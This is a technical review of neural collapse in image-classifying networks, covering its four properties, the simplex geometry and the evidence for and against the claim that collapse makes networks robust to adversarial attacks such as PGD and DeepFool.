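# Neural collapse under adversarial attack and adversarial training

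## Neural collapse and adversarial examples, defined and measured

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in the last layer of image-classifying neural networks when training continues long after the network has fitted its training images. The internal representations of all images in a class gather at one point, and the points for different classes settle at equal distances from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the pattern in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and documented it in three standard network designs on seven image datasets. They held that this geometry makes a network more robust to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier err. Researchers have since tested that claim by attacking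 collapsed networks, and have looked for collapse in networks trained to withstand attack.

### The classifier and the terminal phase of training

In a deep image classifier, the layers before the last one turn an image x into a list of p numbers, the feature vector h(x). A ResNet, a common network design, typically has p = 512 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The last layer is linear. For each of the C classes, it has a weight vector w_c and a bias b_c, and it computes the score ⟨w_c, h(x)⟩ + b_c. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

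Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. For an image of class y with scores z_1 to z_C, this loss is −log(exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j)), where the fraction is the network's probability for the correct class. That probability never quite reaches one, so the loss stays above zero even when the network classifies every training image correctly, and gradient descent can keep lowering it by enlarging the scores and rearranging the features. Papyan and colleagues call training beyond this point the terminal phase of training. In practice, they dated its start from the epoch (one pass through the training data) at which training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on the large ImageNet dataset, because mislabelled images in several datasets can rule out a perfect fit. They trained for 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet, with the same number of images in every class.

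### The four properties and their statistics

Let μ_c be the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and μ_G the average over all classes. The definitions mostly use the centred class mean, μ_c − μ_G, and m_c denotes that vector scaled to length one. Two covariance matrices describe the spread of the features. The within-class covariance Σ_W averages (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all images, and the between-class covariance Σ_B averages (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes.

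The table gives the four properties, NC1 to NC4, with the statistics that Su, Zhang and colleagues plotted when they attacked collapsed networks in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023). Every statistic is zero at perfect collapse.

| Property | What holds in the limit | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| NC1: features collapse to their class means | Σ_W = 0 | tr(Σ_B†Σ_W) |
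| NC2: class means have equal lengths | ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ is the same for every class | Standard deviation of these lengths |
| NC2: class means have equal, maximal angles | ⟨m_c, m_k⟩ = −1/(C−1) for any two classes c and k | Average absolute gap between the cosines and −1/(C−1) |
| NC3: classifier weights align with class means | w_c/‖w_c‖ = m_c | √(Σ_c ‖w_c/‖w_c‖ − m_c‖²) |
| NC4: the nearest class centre decides | The class with the highest score is the class with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖ | Share of images on which the two disagree |

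The NC1 statistic is a ratio of noise to signal. Features can grow or shrink as a whole during training, so a small Σ_W would mean little by itself. Multiplying by an inverse of Σ_B measures the scatter within classes relative to the separation between them. Σ_B has rank at most C − 1 and usually has no ordinary inverse, so the statistic uses the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, marked by the dagger, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it is non-zero and ignores the others. The statistic therefore misses any scatter at right angles to the centred class means. Once those means form a simplex of radius r, the statistic equals (C−1)/r² times the mean squared distance of features from their class means, measured in the directions the centred means span. With ten classes, a value of 0.09 means that a typical feature is about 0.1r from its class mean in those directions.

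Papyan and colleagues divide the same trace by C, the number of classes. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) uses the simpler ratio tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), which counts scatter in every direction. NC1 values from papers that use different formulas therefore can't be compared directly. The same is true of the length measures in NC2, because Papyan and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the lengths by their average, which removes the effect of scale, while the formula of Su and colleagues does not.

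NC3 is surprising because nothing in the architecture forces a weight vector, which is a parameter of the last layer, to point the same way as a class mean, which is an average of data. Papyan and colleagues proved that the alignment follows from NC1 and NC2 if the last layer is optimal for the features it receives. They gave one proof for squared error and another for the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards.

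NC4 follows too, and the algebra is short. With weights proportional to the centred means, and biases that cancel the global mean, ranking the classes by score is the same as ranking them by ⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩. The squared distance from h to a class mean expands to

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩ + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

The first term does not depend on the class, and under NC2 neither does the last, so the class with the nearest mean has the highest score. Papyan and colleagues checked NC4 on test images, using class means from the training images. The network and the nearest-class-centre rule can give the same wrong label, which matters once someone perturbs the images.

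### The simplex

The full name of the configuration in NC2 is simplex equiangular tight frame. Its standard version consists of the columns of the matrix √(C/(C−1)) · (I − 11ᵀ/C), where I is the C × C identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Any rotation or rescaling of it counts as the same shape.

The average cosine between C vectors of length one cannot fall below −1/(C−1), because the squared length of their sum is C plus the C(C−1) cosines between ordered pairs, and it cannot be negative. Vectors that all make the same angle with one another are therefore as far apart as possible when their cosines equal this bound, and their sum is then zero.

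For three classes, the columns of the matrix are (0.816, −0.408, −0.408), (−0.408, 0.816, −0.408) and (−0.408, −0.408, 0.816). Each column has length one and each pair has cosine −1/2, so the three class means lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. With ten classes, the means span nine dimensions and each pair has cosine −1/9, which is an angle of 96.4 degrees. With 100 classes, the angle is 90.6 degrees.

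The distance between two class means at radius r is r√(2C/(C−1)), or about 1.49r for ten classes. A feature exactly at its class mean would have to move half that distance, about 0.75r, before another mean became nearer. This margin is a distance between feature vectors. The size of the image change needed to cross it depends on the map h, which the simplex does not constrain between the training images.

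### Why collapse minimises the loss

Most theory of neural collapse uses the unconstrained features model. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (Mixon, Parshall and Pi, 2020) proposed it, and *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) independently developed it under another name. The model keeps only the network's last layer and treats each training image's feature vector as a free variable, optimized along with the layer's weights and biases. The reasoning is that a large enough network can map its training images to any features. In *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021), the objective is the average cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared norms of the features, weights and biases.

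In this version, minimizing the loss makes the features collapse within each class. With the weights and biases fixed, each image of class c contributes the same function of its own feature vector, cross-entropy plus a squared-length penalty. That function is strictly convex and has a single minimum, so all images of the class end up with the same feature vector.

Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, gave a short proof that minimizing the loss produces the angles of a simplex, assuming one feature vector u_c per class and features and weights of length one. Suppose first that each weight vector equals its class's feature vector. The loss of class c is then log(1 + Σ exp(⟨u_k, u_c⟩ − 1)), where the sum runs over the other classes k. The exponential is convex, so for a given average cosine the sum is smallest when all the cosines are equal. A second convexity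 argument shows that evening out the loss across classes lowers the total. The resulting bound depends only on the squared length of the sum of all the u_c, and is lowest when that sum is zero. Equal cosines and a zero sum give the simplex. They then showed that the best weight vectors do equal the features, as in NC3. The proof requires at least C − 1 feature dimensions, because a simplex with C corners does not fit into fewer.

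Zhu and colleagues proved that, in their version, every global minimum is a collapsed simplex if the classes are balanced and there are at least as many feature dimensions as classes. They also proved that, with more dimensions than classes, every other point where the gradient vanishes has a direction of descent, so there are no false minima where training could get stuck. In their experiments, ResNet18 networks collapsed under three optimisation methods. The networks also collapsed when trained on random labels, which suggests that collapse does not require the images of a class to have anything in common. Fang and colleagues showed that a different arrangement replaces the simplex when some classes have far fewer images than others.

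This model contains no input, which is a serious limitation for studying adversarial examples. Mixon and colleagues define the feature map only on the training set and note that it cannot generalise to a test set. An attacker replaces x by x + δ, but the model does not define the resulting feature, h(x + δ). Su and colleagues drew the same conclusion and called for a theory that goes beyond this model.

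Súkeník and colleagues have since answered a different criticism, that the model is too simple to describe real training. They proved that the optimal solutions of regularised ResNets and transformers approach those of an unconstrained features model as the networks grow deeper. Their theorem concerns the features of the training samples, so it supports using the model to describe where those features end up, but it doesn't establish how h behaves around them.

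### Adversarial perturbations and the PGD attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, chosen so that the network mislabels x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ, and a radius ε limits it. Under the l∞ norm, the attacker may change each number in the image by at most ε. Under the l2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of δ, and the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. Su and colleagues used the usual radii for CIFAR-10, 8/255 for l∞ and 128/255 for l2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing every one by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 radius.

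Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker who knows the network can hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image instead. The projected gradient descent attack, or PGD, does this repeatedly. In its l∞ form, one step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(f(xₖ), y)) ),

where f is the network, L the cross-entropy loss, y the true class and α the step size. Because of the sign function, every pixel moves by the full α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls the result back to within ε of the original image. Su and colleagues took ten steps of 2/255, which could carry a pixel 20/255 from its starting value if nothing held it back, so the projection does real work.

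This version is untargeted: any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and lowers the loss with respect to it,

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇L(f(xₖ), t)) ).

Either attack can reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to about zero. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the radius, and a stronger search may succeed where ten steps did not. Robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, can therefore be interpreted only when the attack and the radius are known.

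### Adversarial training and TRADES

Standard training minimises the loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training puts the attack inside the objective:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated this min-max expression as a saddle-point problem and asked whether ordinary gradient descent can solve the outer part. Their procedure finds a perturbation that maximises the loss, then takes a normal training step on the perturbed image instead of the original. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem, provided the functions are continuously differentiable. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, because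 PGD approximates the maximum and many networks contain units that are not differentiable everywhere. Madry and colleagues also relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell consistently.

In the implementation of Su and colleagues, the perturbations are computed afresh as training proceeds and the unmodified images play no direct part in the weight updates. TRADES, a method that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both kinds of image. Its loss is

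L(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x̄)).

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions for x and for a perturbed version x̄, which measures how far apart the two predicted distributions are. The attack that produces x̄ maximises this divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The constant β weights the second term, and Su and colleagues used β = 6. Adversarial training teaches the network to predict the correct label for the perturbed image, whereas TRADES teaches it to match its own prediction for the clean one. Both methods can produce robust networks, but their objectives differ enough that there is no reason to assume they produce the same geometry in the last layer.

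### Measuring collapse on perturbed images

NC1 to NC4 are defined on the training set, and under standard training the collapse does not fully extend even to unmodified test images. Applying the definitions to perturbed images requires settling two things that the original definitions left open.

Measuring neural collapse on perturbed images requires choosing which class means to use. Means of the perturbed features show whether those features form their own simplex, while means of the clean training features show where the perturbed features lie relative to the simplex formed in training. Su and colleagues used the perturbed means for NC1 to NC4. They added two quantities based on the clean means: how often the nearest-class-centre rule matches the network's output on perturbed images, and how accurate that rule is against the true labels. On clean training images late in training, the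 two quantities are nearly equal. Under a successful attack, the rule can match the network on every image and still have zero accuracy, because both choose the same wrong class. To compare two simplices directly, Su and colleagues averaged the angle between the corresponding class means. For ten classes, this average can be compared with the 96.4 degrees between any two corners of a simplex.

The other choice is whether to group a perturbed image by its true class or by the class the network now predicts. This choice alone can change the result. Suppose an attack moved the features of half of all cat images exactly to the dog mean and the other half exactly to the truck mean. These features would have large scatter and a mean halfway between the dog and truck means if grouped by true class, but no scatter if grouped by predicted class. A high NC1 value on perturbed data grouped by true class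 can therefore occur whether the features are scattered randomly or clustered tightly around the wrong class means.

Grouping images by predicted label is difficult because the simplex measures assume balanced classes, while an untargeted attack pushes far more images into some classes than into others and may leave some empty. Su and colleagues avoided this with a targeted attack that pushes images of class 1 toward class 2, images of class 2 toward class 3, and so on, with the last class pushed toward class 1. When all the attacks succeed, the groups stay equal in size, and true and predicted labels give the same groups under different names. NC1 and NC2 are therefore the same under either labelling. Only NC3 and NC4 still depend on the choice, because they match a class mean to a particular weight vector or output.

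## The 2020 claim that simplex geometry makes networks robust

In their abstract, Papyan and colleagues list better robustness among the benefits that the collapsed geometry "confers" on a network. In their introduction, they describe stability against random and adversarial noise as "theoretically established", but also say more cautiously that convergence to the simplex "tends to occur simultaneously" with gains in adversarial robustness. The claim that collapse makes a network harder to attack needs different evidence from the claim that the two changes happen together, since those changes may have a common cause. Papyan and colleagues supported the causal claim with a theorem about noisy features. They also tracked robustness as collapse proceeded in 21 combinations of dataset and network.

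### The error-exponent theorem

The theorem treats classification as a coding problem of the kind Claude Shannon studied. A sender picks one of C classes at random and transmits its class mean μ_c through a channel that adds noise. The receiver gets h = μ_c + z and guesses the class with a linear classifier. The coordinates of z are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A designer chooses the classifier and the class means, none of which may be longer than one. Without this limit, the designer could make errors as rare as desired by moving the means further apart.

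The noise stands for the scatter that remains within each class, and NC1 sends this scatter towards zero. Papyan and colleagues therefore study the limit of small σ. The error probability P_σ vanishes there for any sensible design, so they compare designs by how fast it vanishes. Their measure is the error exponent,

β = −lim σ² log P_σ as σ → 0.

Roughly, P_σ behaves like exp(−β/σ²), and a larger β means far fewer errors at low noise. They proved that the largest possible exponent is

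β* = C / (4(C−1)),

and that the class means reach it only if they form a simplex. For ten classes, β* is 10/36, or about 0.278.

Papyan and colleagues give the proof, which is mainly geometric, in their supplement. When Gaussian noise is very weak, almost every error comes from the shortest displacement that carries a feature across a decision boundary. If that displacement has length d, the exponent is d²/2. For two means at distance Δ, a boundary halfway between them protects both best, so d is at most Δ/2 and the exponent is at most Δ²/8. This bound is largest when the closest pair of means is as far apart as possible. Among sets of C vectors with length at most one, the simplex maximizes this smallest distance, with Δ = √(2C/(C−1)), and substituting it into Δ²/8 gives β*. The simplex classifier puts its boundaries halfway between the means, so it reaches the bound.

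The simplex has only a modest advantage over less perfect arrangements. Class means at right angles lie √2 apart and have an exponent of 0.25. The ten-class simplex has an exponent 11% larger, which makes errors roughly 16 times rarer at σ = 0.1, though both error rates are below one in ten billion. The exponent's improvement falls to 1% with 100 classes and 0.1% with ImageNet's 1,000. The simplex approaches an orthogonal arrangement as the number of classes grows, as Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022) note in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*.

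Although the theorem concerns random noise, the same geometry gives a worst-case result. The distance d from a class mean to the nearest boundary is also the length of the shortest vector an adversary must add to the feature to change the prediction. Since the simplex maximises d, it is the best arrangement against an adversary who can alter features directly.

### From feature margin to input margin

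A real attacker changes the image. When x becomes x + δ, the feature moves from h(x) to h(x + δ), and the distance it covers depends on how steep the map h is. The Lipschitz constant L measures this steepness. It is the smallest number for which

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of images, so a perturbation δ moves the feature by at most L‖δ‖.

Consider a training image in a perfectly collapsed network whose centred class means have length one. Its feature would have to cover half the distance between two means before the prediction changed, so the image is safe against every perturbation shorter than

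ρ = √(2C/(C−1)) / (2L).

For ten classes, the means lie 1.49 apart and ρ = 0.745/L. NC1 to NC4 determine the numerator but not L, because they describe h at the training images, while L depends on its values everywhere else. To guarantee safety at the usual l2 radius for CIFAR-10, 128/255 (about 0.50), a network would need L ≤ 1.48.

The table applies the formula to two ten-class networks, A and B, that have collapsed equally well but whose Lipschitz constants differ a hundredfold.

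| Network | Length of class means | L | Feature margin | Guaranteed input radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 0.745 | 0.00745 |
| A, with all features multiplied by 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.5 | 0.745 |

The last row shows why the length of the class means doesn't matter by itself. Multiplying every feature by 100 makes the margin between classes 100 times wider, but it also makes h 100 times steeper, so the guaranteed radius stays the same. If the last layer's weights shrink by the same factor, the network gives every image the same scores as before. Feature growth during the terminal phase therefore doesn't by itself make any image harder to attack.

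The radius ρ is only a guaranteed minimum, and a network with a large L may still be robust if h is steep only where no attack on a natural image can reach. But collapsed networks can also differ in their actual robustness, as a toy example shows. Each "image" is a single number, with one training image at −1 for the first class and one at +1 for the second. For two classes, the simplex consists of two opposite points, here the features −1 and +1, and the network classifies an image by the sign of its feature.

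One network computes h(x) = x between the two images, so an attacker has to move either image by a distance of 1 to reach the boundary at zero. In a second network, h rises from −1 at x = −1 to +1 at x = −0.98, falls back to −1 at x = 0.98, and rises again to +1 at x = 1. Here h has a Lipschitz constant of 100, and moving either image by just over 0.01 changes the prediction. Both networks have the same features at the training images, the same class means and the same classifier. Both satisfy NC1 to NC4 perfectly, but an attacker has to move an image only about a hundredth as far to fool the second network.

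Collapse could still help in practice, because the features of test images do not land exactly on the class means. Suppose the class means have length r and a test image's feature lies a distance s from the correct mean. For ten classes, the guaranteed radius is at least (0.745r − s)/L. If further training reduces s from 0.4r to 0.1r while r and L stay the same, the guarantee nearly doubles, from 0.345r/L to 0.645r/L. Tighter clusters could plausibly produce robustness this way, but this depends on L not growing relative to r.

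There is reason to expect L to grow somewhat. If two training images from different classes are a distance D apart, collapse places their features 1.49r apart, so L must be at least 1.49r/D. Before collapse, the features of a cat and a dog in similar poses can lie close together on either side of a boundary. Afterwards they are as far apart as those of any cat and any truck, so h must be steeper between the two images than before. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and theorists have been working since 2022 on why collapsed networks stay fragile.

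Papyan and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument from numerical linear algebra. Solving a system of equations y = Mx can turn small errors in y into large errors in x if the singular values of M, the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions, are very unequal. The non-zero singular values of a simplex are all equal, which gives it some resistance to this amplification. Earlier researchers had linked nearly orthogonal weights to stability against adversarial examples. In Parseval networks (2017), for example, the linear and convolutional layers were constrained to be approximate tight frames, which made the networks more robust.

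The comparison with Parseval networks is imperfect because their constraint applies to layers throughout the network, which limits how steep h can become. Neural collapse regulates only the last layer, which turns features into scores. By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the scores to the image is the product of the last layer's weight matrix and the Jacobian of h, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Collapse makes the weight matrix regular but places no condition on the Jacobian away from the training images. Papyan and colleagues described the benefit as a form of stability "in the last layer", but they also expected the whole network to become more robust to adversaries as training approached the simplex.

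### The DeepFool experiment

Their experiment tested this expectation on images, so it doesn't depend on any assumption about L. They attacked networks at successive points in training with DeepFool, an algorithm from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015). Unlike PGD, which searches within a fixed radius, DeepFool looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the shortest perturbation has an exact formula. If the classifier decides by the sign of f(x) = wᵀx + b, the boundary is a flat surface, and the quickest way to reach it is at right angles:

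r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖².

The length of r is |f(x)|/‖w‖. A deep network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool approximates them. At the current image, it replaces each class's score with a linear approximation and computes the distance to each resulting boundary, which is the gap between two scores divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. It steps to the nearest of these boundaries and repeats the process from the new image until the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this usually took fewer than three steps. They lengthened the final perturbation by 2% to push the image past the boundary.

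They measured a network's robustness as the average of ‖r‖/‖x‖, the perturbation's length divided by the image's. A LeNet trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST scored 0.20, a Network in Network model on CIFAR-10 scored 0.023, and GoogLeNet on ImageNet scored 0.0019. On average, a perturbation about one five-hundredth as long as the image was enough to change GoogLeNet's prediction.

Papyan and colleagues used the same measure. For each combination of seven datasets and three architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), they computed the average relative perturbation for 100 randomly chosen test images during training. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, this average rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the 21 combinations. They reported that most of the improvement in robustness occurred during the terminal phase, when collapse proceeds.

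This supports the milder claim. Growing scores alone don't explain the rise, at least if DeepFool worked on the raw scores, as its formulas assume. Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the gap between them and the difference between their gradients by the same factor, so the estimated distance stays the same. Some other change in the networks late in training therefore made DeepFool need larger perturbations.

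The size of the effect is harder to judge. The mean is almost ten times the median, so a minority of combinations account for nearly all of the total gain. The 11 combinations at or below the median contributed at most 0.28 of the total 5.15, so the other ten must have gained 0.49 each on average, which is more than twice the 2015 LeNet's score on MNIST. Gains that large probably came from simple datasets like MNIST, where the baseline is high, because they would be a 250-fold improvement on a score like GoogLeNet's. The median better represents the typical gain, but its meaning also depends on the dataset. Adding 0.025 would roughly double the 2015 score on CIFAR-10 but raise the one on MNIST by only an eighth. These comparisons are rough because Papyan and colleagues standardised the pixel values before training, which changes ‖x‖ if they measured it afterwards. Relative gains for each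 dataset would have been more informative than pooled differences.

The robustness measure also counts the stability of wrong predictions as much as that of correct ones, because DeepFool looks for any change in the prediction, including a change from a wrong label to the right one. The VGG network on ImageNet finished with a test accuracy of 50%, so about half of the test images in a random sample would have been misclassified before the attack.

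### DeepFool as an upper bound

A perturbation that changes the prediction gives only an upper bound on the length of the smallest one that does. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their algorithm, DeepFool, is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, although they found its results very small in practice. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likewise calls DeepFool a heuristic that does not guarantee minimum distortion but is very effective as an attack.

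The bound's looseness may change as the network trains, so a rising curve does not necessarily indicate rising robustness. Suppose the score gap between the predicted class and its nearest rival is 1 at some image. As the image moves, the gap falls at first by only 0.1 per unit of distance, but then drops steeply and reaches zero at a distance of one unit. DeepFool uses only the initial slope, so it estimates that the boundary is 10 units away and moves the image that far. The label has changed by then, so the algorithm stops and reports a perturbation ten times longer than necessary. A network whose score gap became flatter near its images and steeper a little further away would therefore appear to gain robustness. Collapse could plausibly produce this shape, because it sends many images of a class to a single point. A second attack, such as PGD at several radii, would have helped to check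 for this.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed how much the choice of attack can affect measured robustness. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, gave a relative perturbation of 1.0 for the MNIST LeNet, five times DeepFool's figure. They also continued training a CIFAR-10 network on fast gradient sign examples and measured its robustness with both methods after each extra epoch. DeepFool's estimates showed a loss of robustness after the first extra epoch. The fast gradient sign estimates did not show this loss, and they exaggerated the overall effect of the training. A weak attack can therefore misrepresent both a network's robustness and how it changes during training. DeepFool is subject to the same risk to a smaller degree.

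### Other changes in late training

Even a perfect measure of robustness would not settle whether collapse caused the rise, because the experiment compares early and late epochs of the same run, which differ in more than the amount of collapse. Papyan and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold after one third and two thirds of training, or after one half and three quarters on ImageNet. Any cut made after the training error reached zero falls within the comparison. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, also acted throughout. Either could make the network smoother between training images, whether or not the last layer formed a simplex.

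For each combination, they trained networks at 25 learning rates, or ten on ImageNet, and kept the one with the lowest test error in the last epoch. They then measured improvement over a period ending at that same epoch. If test error and robustness are related, this selection would favour runs in which robustness rose late.

Test accuracy, the other measured benefit, was only loosely related to collapse. It rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points in the terminal phase but fell in three of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, including a drop from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet on ImageNet. Late training changes more about a network than the geometry of its last layer. Isolating the effect of the geometry would require comparing networks with the same training schedule and similar accuracy but different degrees of collapse.

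### Squared loss

Han and colleagues extended the work to networks trained with squared loss, which penalises the squared distance between the scores and a target of one for the correct class and zero for the others. They again found all four collapse properties in three architectures on five datasets. They left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because squared loss needs a scaling trick when there are many classes. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) summarises their experiments as showing faster collapse than under cross-entropy and better adversarial robustness.

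This pairing fits the claim, but it does not isolate the effect of collapse any better than the 2020 experiment did. The two sets of networks differ in their loss function, which may affect robustness in other ways. They also differ in depth in eight of the 15 combinations that the two papers share, because Han and colleagues chose the depths anew. On CIFAR-10, for instance, they used a ResNet50 where the 2020 experiment used a ResNet18.

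Han and colleagues' main theoretical contribution here is a signal-to-noise matrix, Σ_W^(−1/2) M, where the columns of M are the centred class means. Multiplying by Σ_W^(−1/2) rescales the feature space so that the scatter within classes has size one in every direction. The matrix's singular values measure how far apart the classes are in each direction, in units of that scatter. They remark that raising the smallest non-zero singular value makes linear separation more resistant to spherical noise and to adversarial noise of limited Euclidean length.

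They also worked out how these singular values grow in an idealised version of training. Each non-zero singular value ω satisfies

c₁ log ω + c₂ω² + c₃ω⁴ = a + t,

where t is training time, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants common to all the singular values, and a depends on the starting point. For large t the fourth power dominates, so every ω grows without limit, in proportion to the fourth root of t, and the ratios between them tend to one. The classes thus become infinitely well separated relative to their scatter, and equally so in all directions. This strengthens the case for robustness to noise in the features. But the derivation uses the unconstrained features model, which has no input and so no L with which to convert the separation into a distance between images.

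An invariance property in the same paper also counts against the claim. If a symmetric, full-rank matrix A multiplies every feature vector, the best least-squares classifier for the new features makes the same predictions as before, because its weights undo the effect of A. Similarly, in any network, replacing the features h by Ah and the weight matrix W by WA⁻¹ leaves every score unchanged on every image, including perturbed ones, so the network keeps the same adversarial examples. But A can stretch one direction tenfold and turn a perfect simplex into a figure with unequal lengths and angles. Two networks can therefore respond identically to every attack while one satisfies NC2 and NC3 and the other violates both. The simplex shape can't be what makes a network robust, though it might still be a symptom of training that produces robust networks.

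The singular values of the signal-to-noise matrix do not change under A, so they are a better candidate than the angles of the simplex for predicting robustness. But an attacker's success depends on how far a small change in the image can move a feature, and the singular values only compare the separation of the classes with the scatter of the training features.

*Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* gives another reason to doubt the claim. It analyses networks with two classes and concludes that collapse is a property of the training dynamics and occurs whatever the size of the margin that bounds the expected error. The argument is about generalisation, but if collapse occurs at any margin, observing it is also only weak evidence that the margin is large.

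In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the original authors said that collapse also occurs on test data, though much more slowly, and left using measurements of collapse to predict a network's adversarial robustness to future work. A year later, Su and colleagues, who trace the robustness claim to the 2020 and 2022 papers, attacked collapsed networks with PGD and found that the perturbed features no longer formed a simplex.

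## What small attacks do to collapsed features, 2023

The 2020 DeepFool experiment measured how far an image must move before its predicted label changes. Su and colleagues measured where the features go when it does, in a paper posted in November 2023 and revised a year later. They trained networks until the features collapsed, attacked the training images, and recomputed the collapse statistics on the perturbed features. In ordinarily trained networks, small attacks removed the simplex when the features were grouped by true label, but much of it reappeared when they were grouped by the label the network predicted after the attack.

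### Experimental design

Su and colleagues used two convolutional networks, VGG11 and a pre-activation ResNet18, a ResNet with the operations inside each block reordered. They trained both on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 160 by 160 pixel images. They trained for 400 epochs, divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150, and ran each setting three times.

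Their main attack was ten-step l∞ PGD with a radius of 8/255. On ImageNette they took only five steps because the images are larger, but five steps can total 10/255, which is enough to reach the 8/255 limit. They recomputed the perturbations at each epoch they measured, so every point on their curves shows the effect of an attack made for the network at that epoch.

The control was random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, added to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, such noise has a typical Euclidean length of 1.74, the same as the longest perturbation the attack allows. If the attack does damage and the noise doesn't, the direction of the change must be responsible, because the noise is at least as long.

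### Random noise and untargeted attacks

The noise barely affected the collapse. The curves for noisy images were so close to the curves for clean images that Su and colleagues left them out of the plots for standard training.

A linear approximation shows why direction matters this much. Suppose the gap between two scores changes linearly with the image, with gradient g. Noise of standard deviation ε typically changes the gap by ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of g. An attack that moves every pixel value by ε in the most damaging direction changes it by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 pixel values, so the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is at most √3072, or about 55. If the entries of g follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about 44, so the attack changes the gap about 44 times as much as noise of about the same length.

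*The Odds are Odd* (2019), an earlier paper on detecting adversarial examples, reported the same contrast in feature space. It found that adversarial perturbations shifted the features unusually far compared with random noise of about the same size. The shift was along w_y − w_y*, the weight vector of the wrongly predicted class y minus that of the true class y*.

The untargeted attack reduced the networks' accuracy to about zero. When grouped by true class, the perturbed features no longer gathered at one point per class (NC1), and the class means no longer formed a simplex (NC2). Su and colleagues concluded that these means "do not form any geometrically-meaningful structure at all".

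### Cluster leaping

They then grouped the perturbed features by predicted class instead. Because these groups had very different sizes, they used the clean simplex as a fixed reference rather than the usual NC statistics. They subtracted the clean global mean from the average feature of each predicted class and compared the result with the clean mean of that class.

Su and colleagues describe the angle between the two vectors as generally small. To help readers interpret their plots, they compare an angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) with the 1.68 radians (96 degrees) between any two classes. The lengths of the perturbed means, however, varied from class to class. They use the term "cluster leaping" for the way the attack moves a feature from its own class mean to the neighbourhood of another, which they also found on CIFAR-100. The plots of angles and lengths come from a single random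 seed for each network, while the curves of the NC statistics average three runs.

This outcome was not obvious in advance, as Su and colleagues point out, because an untargeted attack only raises the loss on the true class. It has to push the feature away from that class's weight vector, but nothing in the objective names a destination. The gradient shows how a destination can arise anyway. With respect to the feature h, the gradient of the cross-entropy for true class y is

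Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y,

where p_k is the network's probability for class k. In a perfectly collapsed ten-class network, a clean feature gives all nine wrong classes the same small probability q. The weight vectors sum to zero, so the gradient reduces to −10q·w_y. The direction of steepest ascent is therefore straight away from the true class, with no preference among the other nine.

That balance is unstable because probabilities depend exponentially on scores. A slight lead for one wrong class k soon becomes a large one. Once k dominates, the gradient is close to w_k − w_y, which is parallel to the line from the mean of the original class y to the mean of k.

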